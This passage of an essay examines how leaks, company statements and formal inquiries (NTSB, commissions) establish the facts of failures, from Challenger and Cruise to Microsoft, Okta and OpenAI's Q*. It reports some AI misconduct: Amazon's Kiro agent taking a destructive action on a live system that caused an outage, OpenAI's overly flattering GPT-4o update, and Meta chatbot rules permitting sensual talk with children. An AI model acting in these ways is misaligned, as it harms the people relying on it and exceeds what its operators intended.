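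Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, did not want newspapers to treat the session on the seals as a finding. He warned at the same hearing that what looks obvious at first often "turns out later to have a little flaw". The early suspicion was right, however. The Presidential Commission concluded that the trouble began with a faulty joint design, and that managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

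Cook's memo also did not include the most damaging part of the story, from the night before the launch. Two Thiokol engineers, one in Utah and the other at a hotel in Alabama, each described it to a different reporter from National Public Radio (NPR). They said they and several colleagues had tried to get the launch postponed, citing tests of the O-rings and an earlier cold-weather flight on which gas had got past the seals. One of the reporters recalled in a piece carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) that the two accounts matched "in almost every detail".

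The engineers had argued on the same side, so both might have left out whatever weakened their case, and they could have compared notes beforehand. But each described a meeting he had attended, and the many other people there could easily have exposed a fabricated account. Thiokol engineers later gave the commission the same account under oath. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, they testified that company executives and Marshall's project managers had rejected their calls for a delay.

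### Meta's chatbot guidelines

The clearest AI example of a leak that proved accurate is an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. It set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say, and some passages permitted romantic or sensual conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

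Once the company admitted that the document was real, it hardly mattered who had supplied it or why, because the main claim was about what the rules said and the document was the best evidence of that. The document also listed legal, policy and engineering staff among its approvers, which made it hard to blame one careless author.

But the leaked rules were weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved. The document could not show how often chatbots had held such conversations, or with how many children. It also could not show whether the rules had caused the behaviour, since a model can fail to follow a guideline or misbehave without one. Meta had the chat logs, which might have contained the answers. The leak was accurate, but readers who took the story as proof of widespread harm concluded more than it supported.

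### Bloomberg's spy chips

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The magazine said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 people, nearly all unnamed, including national security officials and company insiders.

Bloomberg cited seventeen sources, but readers could not tell how many had examined a board and how many had only heard about one. It published neither a photograph of an actual chip nor a document describing one. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist and one of the few people it named, said afterwards that he had explained to a reporter how such an attack could work in theory. He was uneasy that the published account matched his examples so closely.

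Apple, Amazon and Supermicro disputed specific events, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a lie would have had serious consequences. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm tested a sample of Supermicro's boards and found no malicious chips, although Supermicro had hired the firm.

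Bloomberg's story appears to have failed on the basic fact of whether boards were doctored, rather than on scale or cause. Bloomberg has never retracted it, and in 2021 published a longer story with further sources. The claim can't be conclusively ruled out because nobody can inspect every board. But an attack of this kind would leave physical evidence, and nobody has publicly produced a doctored board in eight years, so the story now looks very unlikely to have been right as written.

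The story may have grown out of a real incident. Apple suggested that the sources had confused the alleged chips with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver, a piece of software, on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs. This is only Apple's guess. If it is correct, the sources were honestly mistaken, and people retelling the incident turned a small software problem into an international hardware plot.

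### Cambridge Analytica

Claims about the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had much better evidence, but some failed too. In March 2018, Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told The Observer and The New York Times that the firm had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz app, and the firm used it to build profiles of American voters. Wylie had been there at the time and had documents to prove it. Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people, more than the newspapers had first reported.

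Much of the public went on to believe a larger claim, that Cambridge Analytica had a psychological weapon that helped win the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election in 2016. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, seized the firm's servers and reported its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. It found that the firm had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. It also found that the firm built its models mostly with commonly available tools, and that some staff worried about how its leaders described its influence.

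The claims about the data collection and its scale held up, but the claim about Brexit did not. Nobody established that the firm's profiling had swung votes. The regulator's findings make that idea doubtful but do not refute it, because the regulator was investigating data protection and did not try to measure whether any advertisement changed anybody's mind.

Wylie left the firm in 2014, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what it did in 2016. Some of the exaggeration came from the firm. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, wrote in a trade magazine in early 2016 that the firm had already helped "supercharge" the social media campaign of Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group. He later denied it had done any such work. When insiders and journalists repeat a firm's sales pitch as an accusation, the claim can look like an admission against interest, even though the firm made it to win clients.

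### The letter about Q*

The report about Q* (pronounced "Q-star") shows how a leak can be right about a project but wrong about its role in events. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him days later. On 22 November, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to Q*, a project whose model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Two unnamed sources said the letter was one of several factors in the board's decision.

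Reuters said it had been unable to see the letter. The Verge then quoted a person who said the board had never received such a letter. The public therefore had conflicting anonymous accounts of a letter that nobody had published.

The report was right that Q* existed. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" when asked about it a week later, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the work had continued under the name Strawberry. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that came out of that work. It has never been publicly settled whether researchers sent the board a letter about Q*.

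The claim about what caused Altman's dismissal has fared worst. OpenAI commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and the company's summary of it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, also explained the vote by saying that he had withheld information from the board and misled it.

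Even if the letter was real, the people who wrote it could be reliable about their own fears without being good judges of why the directors acted. Reuters' two sources may have known about both the letter and the dismissal and assumed that one had led to the other. That mistake is easy to make inside a company in crisis, where almost everyone has a theory about a decision that few of them witnessed.

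### Whether a bad motive makes a leak false

Companies often respond to a leak by attacking the leaker's motive. In his 1984 study of Washington's press relations, the political scientist Stephen Hess wrote that people leak to feel important, to earn a reporter's goodwill, to promote or block a policy, to settle a score, to test an idea on the public, or to expose wrongdoing. Company insiders also leak for money or out of rivalry, and a single leak may have several motives.

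There is a reasonable argument against trusting leakers who want to hurt a company, since they gain from a damaging story whether or not it is true. If they would have told the story either way, hearing it from them is no evidence that it is true. A bad motive makes a leak more likely when the claim is false, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

That conclusion follows only if the grudge makes false leaks more likely without doing the same for true ones. Suppose an angry employee would report a failure 60% of the time if it happened and 30% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is then 2, down from the 4 assumed earlier for an ordinary leak, but the leak would still raise a reader's estimate that the failure happened from 30% to 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a grudge can weaken a leak as evidence without making it worthless. The failure may also have caused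 the grudge, if the employee is angry because managers ignored a warning.

These cases give little support to the argument that leakers with an agenda are unreliable. The Boeing commenter openly wanted the board to remove executives who, in the writer's view, put schedule above safety, but the claims about factory records held up. Cambridge Analytica said that Wylie had left to set up a rival company, which would give him commercial and personal reasons to attack it, yet his documents about the Facebook data were real. The Thiokol engineers seem to have acted from conscience and grief, and one told NPR that he had "fought like hell" to stop the launch. They also had an interest in making their opposition known, but the commission confirmed their warning.

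Sincere sources can also be wrong. Nobody has shown that Bloomberg's sources acted in bad faith, and the researchers who reportedly worried about Q* may have been sincere. In these cases, whether a claim held up depended mostly on the source's access. People were right about records they had read and meetings they had attended, but wrong about things they had inferred or heard from others.

The effect of money is harder to test with these cases, because none of the leakers is known to have been paid for the leak. The healthcare figures from Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggest that rewards bring forward people who would otherwise keep quiet, but they don't show how many false accusations rewards also bring.

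Knowing a leaker's motive does help in judging what they may have left out. People with an agenda can mislead by choosing which pages to hand over, even when every page is genuine. They also have the most freedom when they explain causes, because the records seldom settle those. The Boeing commenter's complaints about executives were explanations of this kind, so a careful reader would have trusted them less than the claim about the missing record. Knowing the motive can also suggest whom to ask next. In the Q* case, people close to the board and people close to Altman had opposite reasons to care how the dismissal looked, so an account from either side needed checking with the other.

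### What reporters can check

Most readers depend on reporters to choose which leaked claims to publish and to test them. Gates did this with the door-plug comment in his Seattle Times article, *Boeing mechanics in Renton mis-installed piece that blew off plane, whistleblower says*. He did not know who had written the comment, but he confirmed with a current Renton mechanic and a former production manager that repairs of this kind worked as the writer described. He also confirmed that the description of the two computer systems was accurate.

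Those checks showed that the writer knew the factory, but not that the events had happened to this aircraft, because a Boeing employee inventing the story would have passed them too. Gates came closer to confirming the events with a separate source who knew about the repair and said that Boeing's mechanics, not Spirit's, had opened and closed the plug. This partly corroborated the comment and added to it, since the comment had not said who did this. The NTSB later confirmed that Boeing staff opened the plug but could not identify who closed it.

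The commenter said that Boeing had recorded 392 defects in a year at that spot on 737 fuselages. Gates also pointed out that this did not mean 392 faulty aircraft, since ten loose rivets on one plug would count as ten defects.

A company can make a leak easier or harder to check. Boeing declined to comment on the allegations because of the continuing investigation, according to an NPR piece carried by Michigan Public (2024). The piece also noted that investigators might be able to confirm the account from Boeing's own records. This was useful to know because the claim was specific enough to test, and a body with the power to test it was already investigating. Reuters was able to confirm the Meta document with the company before publishing. For Q*, Reuters could only report that it had not seen the letter, and many retellings dropped that caveat.

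Reporters' choices also affect which leaks people remember. Many people commented under the Leeham News article, and journalists picked out the comment that gave dates, system names and a sequence of events. People remember it largely because it turned out to be right, so we can't infer much from this case about how often anonymous comments are accurate.

### Why institutions put up with some leaks

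Leaks are often damaging, yet institutions don't try as hard as they could to stop them. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch. In his study of the US executive branch, Pozen argues that this is only part of the reason, and that many senior officials benefit from a permissive culture, partly because real leaks give cover to the stories they plant themselves.

Leaks are useful partly because agencies classify far too much and authority is scattered among many offices, so official channels often fail to get information to people who need it. Leaks also make government secrecy easier for Congress and the public to accept, because they can expect some serious abuses to come out anyway. Officials who leak too much are more likely to lose access or standing than to be prosecuted. On this view, leakiness is mostly an adaptation that suits many of the people in charge, rather than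 a breakdown of control.

The Challenger hearing shows how an institution can treat a leaked warning as evidence that its system works. Rogers asked NASA's acting administrator, William Graham, whether it was normal for employees to write critical memos about possible dangers. Graham agreed that it was, called such self-criticism one of NASA's strongest characteristics, and said he wouldn't be surprised if more issues emerged. But the commission later found that managers had failed to act on such warnings.

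Pozen's theory probably applies only partly to AI companies. Like governments, they have reasons to stay friendly with reporters and brief them without attribution, and their staff may resent a hunt for leakers. But a company has fewer competing centres of power than a government, and it can dismiss someone without proving a crime, as OpenAI did in 2026 with three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Managers are also likely to tolerate some leaks more than others, because they have far more reason to pursue someone who reveals that a new model escaped a test than someone who talks up its abilities. If so, the leaks that harm a company least will be the most common, and reporters will hear more about what its models can do than about how they fail.

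## What companies say first and how it changes

The company that holds most of the evidence about a failure also has the most to lose from what that evidence shows. Lying is risky because a log or an employee may expose the lie later, but a company can mislead people without lying. It can leave out the worst part, give a number before anyone has finished counting, name a cause without evidence, choose a category so narrow that a misleading statement is literally true, or stay silent after finding a mistake in what it published.

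### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise truthfully told reporters that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but did not tell them that its own car had then dragged her. The video it showed them ended just before its car hit her. Cruise saw an urgent need to correct early media reports, which had wrongly blamed its car for the first collision. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, and the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, blamed a "myopic focus" on correcting that error. Cruise's spokesman wrote in an internal message,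 "We have no obligation to share anything with the press" (Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024)).

Cruise gave regulators only a little more information. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Some of the staff briefing officials learned of it only as they watched the video with them, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it heard about the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

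Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report that the federal road safety regulator required within a day of the crash. It sent the regulator the full video that same afternoon but did not correct the written account in its next report, ten days after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The utilities commission fined it another $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

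Much of the public information about who knew what at Cruise comes from Quinn Emanuel's commissioned review. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and published messages that embarrassed its client. But it interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm reported nothing about GM's internal discussions.

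In its January 2024 review, Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging in meetings by playing the video. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The charge concerned Cruise's written report rather than the meetings, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the review, but anyone who had read only the review would have judged Cruise's intentions more kindly.

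### Yahoo's and Okta's numbers

Early counts of data breach victims can be too high or too low. Okta, which appears twice in this table, sells software that manages logins for other companies.

| Breach | First figure | Later figure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2013 | More than 1 billion accounts (14 December 2016) | All 3 billion accounts (3 October 2017) | 293 days |
| Okta, January 2022 | Up to 366 customers (March 2022) | 2 customers (19 April 2022) | About 4 weeks |
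| Okta, autumn 2023 | 134 customers (3 November 2023) | Nearly everyone who used its support system (late November 2023) | Under 4 weeks |

Yahoo's first figure was a minimum, so "more than 1 billion" was literally true even though the real number was three times as large. Yahoo revised it only after the telecoms company Verizon had bought the business and obtained new evidence. (The 500 million accounts that Yahoo announced in September 2016 belonged to a separate breach in 2014, so that number was not an earlier estimate of the same thing.)

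Okta's 2022 figure was a maximum, counting every customer whose data a contractor's support staff had handled over five days. Investigators later found that the attacker had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes. In this case the cautious early figure overstated the damage, which a company worried only about its image would be unlikely to do.

The 2023 figure of 134 customers was too low because it counted only those whose support files the attacker had opened. The attacker had also downloaded a list of the support system's users, with names and email addresses. Okta's investigators had tried to recreate that download, but apparently with a filter on, so their copy was smaller than the attacker's file. They found the mistake when they noticed the difference in size. It looks like an honest error, and Okta corrected it fairly quickly. But for more than three weeks, most customers believed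 they were among the 99% who were unaffected, while attackers could have been using their staff's details to send convincing fake emails.

### Microsoft's explanation of the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The fullest public account of how Microsoft explained the theft is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US government panel of officials and industry experts.

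Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key. On 6 September 2023, it published a blog post that appeared to explain how they had done it. According to the post, a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which wrongly contained the key. Staff had then moved the file to a less secure network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account.

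Microsoft admitted in the post that it had no logs of the theft itself and called this route only "the most probable mechanism". But it said its investigation had found that the crash dump contained the key. Microsoft's staff had never found such a file and had only worked out that one could have existed. A careful reader would have noticed the hedge about the theft but trusted the claim about the file.

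Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and told the board in November 2023. It did not tell the public until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material", and that explaining how it was deciding whether to update the post would reveal privileged legal advice.

The board disagreed with Microsoft about whether the errors mattered. Customers who believe a company has found a security flaw will assume it has fixed the flaw. If nobody knows how the key got out, another key could get out the same way. Microsoft's corrected post still named a similar route as its leading hypothesis, which may turn out to be right. Any investigator under pressure could make the mistake of presenting that hypothesis as a finding, but Microsoft chose to leave the mistake uncorrected for months.

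### Amazon and the word "AI"

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. Four unnamed people described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one cost-tracking service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers had contacted it about the problem.

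The two sides agree on most of the facts. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It could easily have been both, since the permissions allowed Kiro to do the damage and Kiro chose the action that did it. If either had been missing, the outage probably wouldn't have happened. Amazon also argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, or if a person made the change by hand. That is true, but a customer considering Kiro would want to know whether a competent engineer with the same permissions would have made the same choice.

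Amazon could help settle this by publishing its records. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, so the records should also show whether it did so this time and who approved.

In its strongest and narrowest denial, Amazon called the FT's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the FT named the wrong division, but the denial did not dispute its more important claim, that AI tools had been involved in a second disruption. Many readers of the denial must have concluded that there had been no second event.

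A similar argument followed in March, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that none of the incidents "involved AI-written code" and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. The phrase "AI-written code" excludes this incident, but Amazon went further and called its cause "unrelated to AI".

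The deletion may have been an attempt to hide an awkward finding, or a manager may have cut a claim that no one had checked. Amazon says the FT changed its account too, correcting some of its first assertions.

### How often companies deny AI incidents

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues tried to count the different kinds of responses to AI incidents. They used a language model to extract and classify responses from 9,705 entries in three public collections, with one news article representing each entry. The model found and classified responses in 6,893 entries. Depending on the collection, 3.3% to 4.4% of these entries included denial or avoidance by the responsible party, while 30% to 43% included investigations.

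The low figure does not mean that companies usually admit fault, because the study does not count a company as in denial if it disputes technical claims while fixing the problem. Amazon's February reply would not count because Amazon added safeguards. Cruise's first statements might not count either, unless the reporter already knew about the dragging. The figure also includes at least one doubtful case, in which an executive only brushed off a protester.

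The larger gap concerns companies that say nothing. The model found no company response in 2,803 entries, either because the article mentioned none or because it wasn't really about an incident. Denial or avoidance appears in 288 entries, or 3% of the full set. Counting every entry without a response as silence would raise that share to 32%. Popchanovska and colleagues think their figure is too low because a company's silence rarely makes the news.

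### What a company stands to lose

The risk of legal liability gives companies a reason to say little. Plaintiffs can quote an early admission in court, and once a company has publicly named a cause, its lawyers can't easily retract it. Privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, also gives companies a reason to run internal inquiries through lawyers. Even if such an inquiry is thorough, the public may see only what the company agrees to release.

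A pending sale of shares or of the whole company makes bad news more expensive. Yahoo's security team knew within days of the 2014 breach that hackers had stolen user data, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Yahoo told investors nothing for almost two years, and in its July 2016 sale agreement with Verizon, it denied any significant breach. After Yahoo's disclosures, Verizon cut its price by $350 million. The SEC later fined what was left of Yahoo $35 million.

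A fine that is small next to the cost of disclosure may deter concealment only if discovery is almost certain. If disclosure would have cost Yahoo $350 million immediately, and concealment would have cost that plus the $35 million fine but only if discovered, then concealment had the lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery was above 91% (350 divided by 385). This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost trust, which would lower the threshold, and Yahoo's managers may never have reasoned this way.

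Companies have more reason to disclose failures when they need a regulator's permission to operate. Cruise could not carry passengers without permits, and its failure to volunteer that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian became part of the DMV's case for suspending it. The timing was also bad for Cruise's parent, GM, which reported its earnings the same day, as Welch (2024) noted in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. Legal deadlines also force companies to report before they know very much, which leads to some early errors.

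Amazon had business reasons to prefer "user error" as the explanation for the outage, though these don't make its account false. AWS had revenue of $35.6 billion in the quarter before the dispute, and Amazon sells Kiro to outside developers. It had also set a target for 80% of its own developers to use AI coding tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon could address careless permissions with a new rule, and did so by requiring a second person to review such access, but a tool that makes destructive choices would be much harder to sell.

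A statement's effect on reputation is less predictable. Situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs, sorts an organisation's public responses into denying, playing down and making amends. Which one works depends on how much blame the public already assigns to the organisation. Denial may protect a company that was not responsible, but if evidence later shows that the company was responsible, it has to answer for the denial as well as the failure.

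### Whether it pays to disclose first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before somebody else does. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated a company as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis, and that people who rated it as more credible thought the crisis was less severe. Experiments like this isolate the effect of disclosing first, but they use short, invented stories, and participants have no money or safety at stake.

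Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that firms disclosed themselves with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers mostly attribute the difference to firms hiding the worse attacks, which would have reduced share values more in any case. They estimated that managers disclose once investors already think there is a 40% chance of an attack.

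Disclosing a failure before others do seems to help a company's credibility. But nobody has shown that it benefits the company when the news is very bad and would otherwise probably stay secret, which is when the public most needs to hear it.

### Early warnings and candid post-mortems

An early warning can be valuable even before anyone understands the cause. On 8 December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen its own testing tools, and published ways to detect them. Five days later, it revealed that the attackers had got in through a software update from SolarWinds, a supplier to thousands of companies and government agencies. If FireEye had waited for a full explanation of the breach, defenders elsewhere would have lost time. Its shares fell sharply after the first announcement but had more than recovered by the end of the month. However, FireEye sells help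 with breaches, so the news also gave potential customers a reason to buy its services.

The Microsoft case shows that speaking early and waiting can both do harm. Microsoft held back information from the US cybersecurity agency because it wanted to be more certain about the cause. But it gave Britain's National Cyber Security Centre an early theory that the hackers were stealing login tokens from phones and other devices. The centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, and the theory was wrong. Microsoft could have prevented some of that wasted work by sharing what it had observed, such as which accounts the hackers had opened and when, and clearly marking the theory as a guess.

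AI companies published some fairly candid accounts in 2025. OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April, began withdrawing it three days later and published a first explanation on 29 April, saying it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the company had gone ahead because other test results and feedback from trial users were positive. It called that the wrong decision. The second account was more useful than the first largely because it covered who knew what before the launch, the information companies have the most reason to omit.

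Anthropic published a post-mortem on 17 September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had become worse. It blamed three overlapping technical faults and gave dates for each. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of task. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on 5 August, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. The company admitted that its tests had not detected the decline users were noticing, and that its privacy rules had made it harder for engineers to examine the faulty conversations.

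These details let outsiders check parts of the account. Users who had saved strange answers could compare their dates with Anthropic's, and engineers elsewhere could judge whether the faults would produce such answers. But outsiders had to trust the 16% figure because only Anthropic had the records behind it. They also had to trust Anthropic's claim that it never lowers a model's quality because of heavy demand.

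## How formal investigations reach findings, and how they fail

An investigator with legal powers can demand records a company would otherwise keep private. People who propose official inquiries into software or AI failures often model them on the NTSB. Its investigation of a 2025 collision over Washington shows what its procedure adds to a leak or a company statement.

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died.

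### From the wreckage to a probable cause

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders, the maintenance records and every internal memo about the event after an accident. This duty applies without a preservation order. The NTSB can enter the site, take records away and subpoena anything else, and it alone decides how and when anyone tests the evidence. A reporter has none of these powers. But the duty to preserve evidence starts only with the accident, so it could not have saved Boeing's factory video.

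The NTSB then admits outside organizations to the investigation as parties, because it has only about 400 staff and needs people who know the equipment. In the Washington case, the parties it named 12 days after the collision included the airline, the helicopter's maker, the Army, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the unions for pilots and controllers. A party can't send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants. It must hand over the findings of any internal review, and it can lose its party status for withholding information.

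Parties work in specialist groups under NTSB staff. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article for the pilots' union, reports that there were 13 groups in this case. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, each group's chairman writes a factual report and asks the parties in the group to check it. This is a stronger check than a company gives its own statement, because the parties have conflicting interests. The controllers' union would probably notice an error that favoured the Army, and vice versa, but an error that suited every party might still get through.

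Investigators also interview witnesses, who may each bring one representative. The representative can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. The controller on duty in Washington said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. Investigators compared this with the traffic records, which showed a peak of ten aircraft around that time. In the last two minutes he had up to 12 aircraft and exchanged 29 radio transmissions with the pilots, and investigators concluded that he had probably become overwhelmed again. If somebody had leaked only the interview, the public would have had his admission without the evidence supporting it.

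The NTSB publishes a preliminary report about a month after an accident. It can also warn people before it has established a cause. On 7 March 2025, 37 days after the collision, it issued urgent recommendations on helicopter flights near the airport, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

Tests and comparisons of records take much longer, but they can reveal things that no witness knew. The controller had told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to another runway. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the helicopter's own recorder shows the word never reached the crew. Seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8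 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. Only someone with both recordings could discover the difference between what the controller said and what the crew heard. The helicopter's altimeter also probably read about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the crew may have believed they were under the route's 200-foot limit.

The NTSB's work also corrected an impression left by an early leak. The day after the collision, The New York Times reported that an internal FAA report had called the tower's staffing "not normal for the time of day and volume of traffic". One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and the NTSB agreed that this had hurt his performance. However, it found that enough staff were present to separate the two jobs and that the supervisor could have done so. The tower was below its target staffing level, but that was not why one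 person had both jobs.

The NTSB may then hold a public hearing, where witnesses testify under oath. Only NTSB staff, board members and the parties may ask questions, and they may not ask about fault or legal liability. The Washington hearing lasted 33 hours over three days. Witnesses have to face follow-up questions from engineers and rival organisations, whereas a company spokesperson can end a phone call with a reporter.

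The NTSB's staff write the draft report, and the parties do not help write the analysis. The parties can propose their own findings and recommendations, but these go into the public case file, so a company that wants to blame somebody else has to do it openly. The board members then vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations at a public meeting.

On 27 January 2026, the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on the Washington collision. It blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and for failing to act on earlier warnings. It also criticised the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. Most of the first 15 findings rule out possible causes, such as fatigue, weather and mechanical failure. Leakers and companies seldom rule out causes, partly because showing that something did not matter takes a lot of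 work.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. For about two decades the board had urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board found that a collision-avoidance system using this technology could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The Senate passed a bill to require the equipment, but the House failed to pass it in February 2026. A month later, the NTSB said a revised House bill would address its recommendations.

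### How long it takes

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation in 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. A presidential commission investigated the Challenger disaster much faster.

| Event | Investigator | Date of findings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | Presidential commission | June 1986 | Just over 4 months |
| Washington collision, 29 January 2025 | NTSB | 27 January 2026 | 12 months |
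| Alaska Airlines door plug, 5 January 2024 | NTSB | June 2025 | 17 months |
| Baltimore bridge collapse, 26 March 2024 | NTSB | 18 November 2025 | Almost 20 months |

The number of deaths and the difficulty of the case don't fully explain how long an investigation takes. The Washington case produced more than 19,000 pages of public records, and the staff worked through a long government shutdown, yet they finished it five months faster than the door plug case, in which nobody died. The Washington case presumably got priority.

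President Reagan gave the Challenger commission 120 days to report. The commission suspected the booster joint early, and NASA's own engineers did much of the technical analysis. A commission investigating a less prominent failure could not count on the same help. Even four months is a long time for an AI incident, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### What a subpoena can miss

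An investigator can't subpoena a document without some idea that it exists. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving that fuel vapour in the centre tank could have caused the explosion. It later emerged that the company had studied fuel vapour in the same tank on military versions of the aircraft. The NTSB still concluded in 2000 that vapour in the tank had exploded, but seeing the study earlier might have saved time.

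After the episode, the NTSB asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to examine its methods. RAND called the party system essential because manufacturers know their aircraft best, but warned of a conflict of interest when a party expects to be sued over the same accident. A party must tell the NTSB if it conducts an internal review, which partly addresses this conflict but depends on the party's honesty. An insider who knows the title of a missing study could help an investigator more than an insider who has a theory about the crash.

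### The Post Office and its software

A formal process can fail when it relies on a company's assurances about its own software, as happened in the Horizon scandal. From 1999, Britain's Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in thousands of branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, had to repay any money the system showed as missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

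Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts began to presume that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence otherwise. The subpostmasters could rarely do so because Fujitsu held the error records. In 2007, a judge ordered Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, to repay a shortfall of about £26,000 and to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000. The judge was independent and could compel evidence, but he had to decide between two sides, and only the Post Office could find out what the software had done.

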